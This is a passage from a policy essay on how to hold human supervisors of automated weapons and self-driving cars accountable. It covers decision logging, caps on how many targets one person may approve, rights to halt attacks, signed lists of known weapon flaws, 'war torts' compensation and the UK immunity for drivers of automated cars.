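Combat systems already record a good deal, and investigators used those records to establish that Aegis had tracked Flight 655 correctly. A more useful rule, still only a proposal, would require a record of the supervisor's side of each decision: what his screen displayed, what else he could have called up, how many other decisions were waiting and how long he had. This would help an inquiry distinguish a Patriot crew with no wider picture from an officer who ignored a warning.

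An incomplete record could hurt the officer, though. "Approved after four seconds" looks careless unless the log also shows the 199 other recommendations that hour. Longo adds that operators may act with later reviews in mind. An officer who knows that the log records his response time could wait a minute before pressing the button, just to look careful.

A military rule could cap how many targets one person may approve in an hour, much as civil air traffic managers limit how many aircraft enter a controller's sector and hold flights on the ground when it is full. Directive 3000.09 does not contain such a cap. If the cap were 20 and a system produced 200 targets in an hour, the commander would have to find nine more people, slow down, or openly accept that nobody had checked the rest. This would put the responsibility on whoever set the pace. A cap makes no sense against a salvo of incoming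 missiles, where the better safeguard is to limit in advance what the system may shoot at.

**Written authority to refuse or halt.** Soldiers already have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and on US Army firing ranges anyone who sees a danger can call a ceasefire. Neither rule helps much when an officer suspects that a target is out of date. A new rule could let him halt an attack under stated conditions, such as a lost radio link or intelligence older than a set limit, and forbid his superiors to punish him for it, though they could still quietly mark him down in an evaluation. Halting is also far riskier in battle than on a range, so the conditions would have to be narrow.

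**Senior sign-off for known limitations.** The Pentagon's system-safety rules partly do this already. They require designated officials to accept known hazards before people use the equipment, and only the most senior officials can accept the most serious ones. Directive 3000.09 adds its own approvals. These rules seem to lack a short, signed list of the weapon's known weaknesses that reaches the crew and that officials must sign again when tests reveal a new one. Testers knew that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. A list would have warned the crews and recorded which senior officer had accepted the flaw before anyone died, though it would not have fixed the software. Unlike Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check", it would commit the officer only to risks he knew about and could refuse.

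**Compensation without a guilty individual.** The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts" in 2016. She argued that an autonomous weapon could do what looks like a war crime even if no one acted intentionally or recklessly, and that the state using the weapon should then be responsible for the harm. In a 2022 article, she extended the idea to lawful attacks that injure civilians. International law already requires states to make reparation for their violations, but it gives individual victims no general right to claim it, and the United States treats most payments for combat deaths as voluntary. No country has adopted war torts.

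Under her proposal, the families of the people in the lorries could receive compensation without proving that the commander was careless. That would remove one reason to look for a scapegoat and give the state a financial reason to test its drones. But a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of war, and any state might deny that the missile was its own, as Trump did after Minab. The proposal would work best with an independent body that could establish whose weapon it was.

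### Would protected supervisors stop paying attention?

A supervisor who cannot be punished has one less reason to stay alert. This matters less in an authorised British car, because the law doesn't require him to watch the road. He only has to stay ready to respond to a transition demand, and he still has reasons to do so. He loses his immunity if he ignores the demand for too long, and he can still be charged for being drunk. He is also inside the car, so he could be hurt if he fails to take over.

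No one has yet driven under this immunity, so there is no direct evidence of its effect. The Department for Transport asked the public for evidence on how safely people can resume control after they have stopped paying attention. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping gives drivers at least ten seconds to take over, while the British Act requires only that the period be long enough, as far as is reasonably practicable. Even ten seconds may not be enough for everyone, since drivers in one experimental condition that Zhang and colleagues reviewed took almost twice that long on average.

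If the period is too short, the immunity will run out while the user is still working out what is happening. He would then be legally responsible before he had real control, which is the problem the Act was meant to solve. The draft safety principles do not address this. The Department for Transport's consultation paper on them, *Automated Vehicles*, leaves the handing back of control to the wider framework.

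The objection is stronger for supervisors whose job is to watch, such as a Patriot crew. They are often far from the people they might kill, and an immunity as broad as the British one could protect someone who switched off an alarm to sleep. Just culture is a better model, because it protects honest mistakes but still allows punishment for serious misconduct.

An armed service can also make people explain their decisions without threatening to punish them for what they could not control. This milder kind of accountability reduced automation bias among students but not among professional pilots, and both groups had reliable instruments to check. A service that wants attentive supervisors would probably gain more by giving them something useful to check than by keeping the threat of undeserved blame, which can only work where supervisors can exercise control.
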